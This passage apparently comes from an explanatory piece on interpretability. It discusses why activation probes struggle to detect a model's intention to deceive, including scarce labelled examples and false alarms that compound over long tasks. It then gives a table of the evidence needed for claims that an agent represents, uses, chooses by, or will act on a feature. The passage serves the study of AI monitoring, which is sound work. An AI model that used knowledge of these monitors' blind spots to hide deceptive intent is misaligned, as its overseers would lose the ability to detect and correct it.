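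However, activations wouldn't provide a full record of the model's reasons. Training a probe requires examples with known answers, which are hard to collect for something like an intention to deceive. Even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model will do, as in those games. Longer tasks also produce more false alarms. If a probe wrongly raises an alarm on one step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

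### How much evidence does a claim need?

People who rely on an explanation should check which claim its evidence supports. In this table, X could be a threat on the board, a planned route or the position of another car. Each claim needs the evidence in its own row and in the rows above it.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent represents X" | A probe or named feature detects X in situations not used to fit or name it, including some where X occurs without its usual accompaniments. It does clearly better than the same method on the raw input and on an untrained network. | High accuracy in ordinary situations |
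| "The agent uses X" | Changing the representation of X changes the agent's actions in the way X implies, and changes of similar size elsewhere don't. | A drop in performance, or a change in another probe's reading |
| "The agent chose this move because of X" | In this situation, removing the representation of X shifts the choice from this move towards a stated alternative. The test uses the deployed version with its search and other software, and reports how much of the choice remains unexplained. | X was present, active and a good reason for the move |
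| "The agent will act on X in new situations" | Researchers write down predictions and then test them in new kinds of situations, including ones an adversary has found. The predictions beat those from a simple method that ignores the network's internals, and they hold again after retraining. | Successful interventions in familiar situations |
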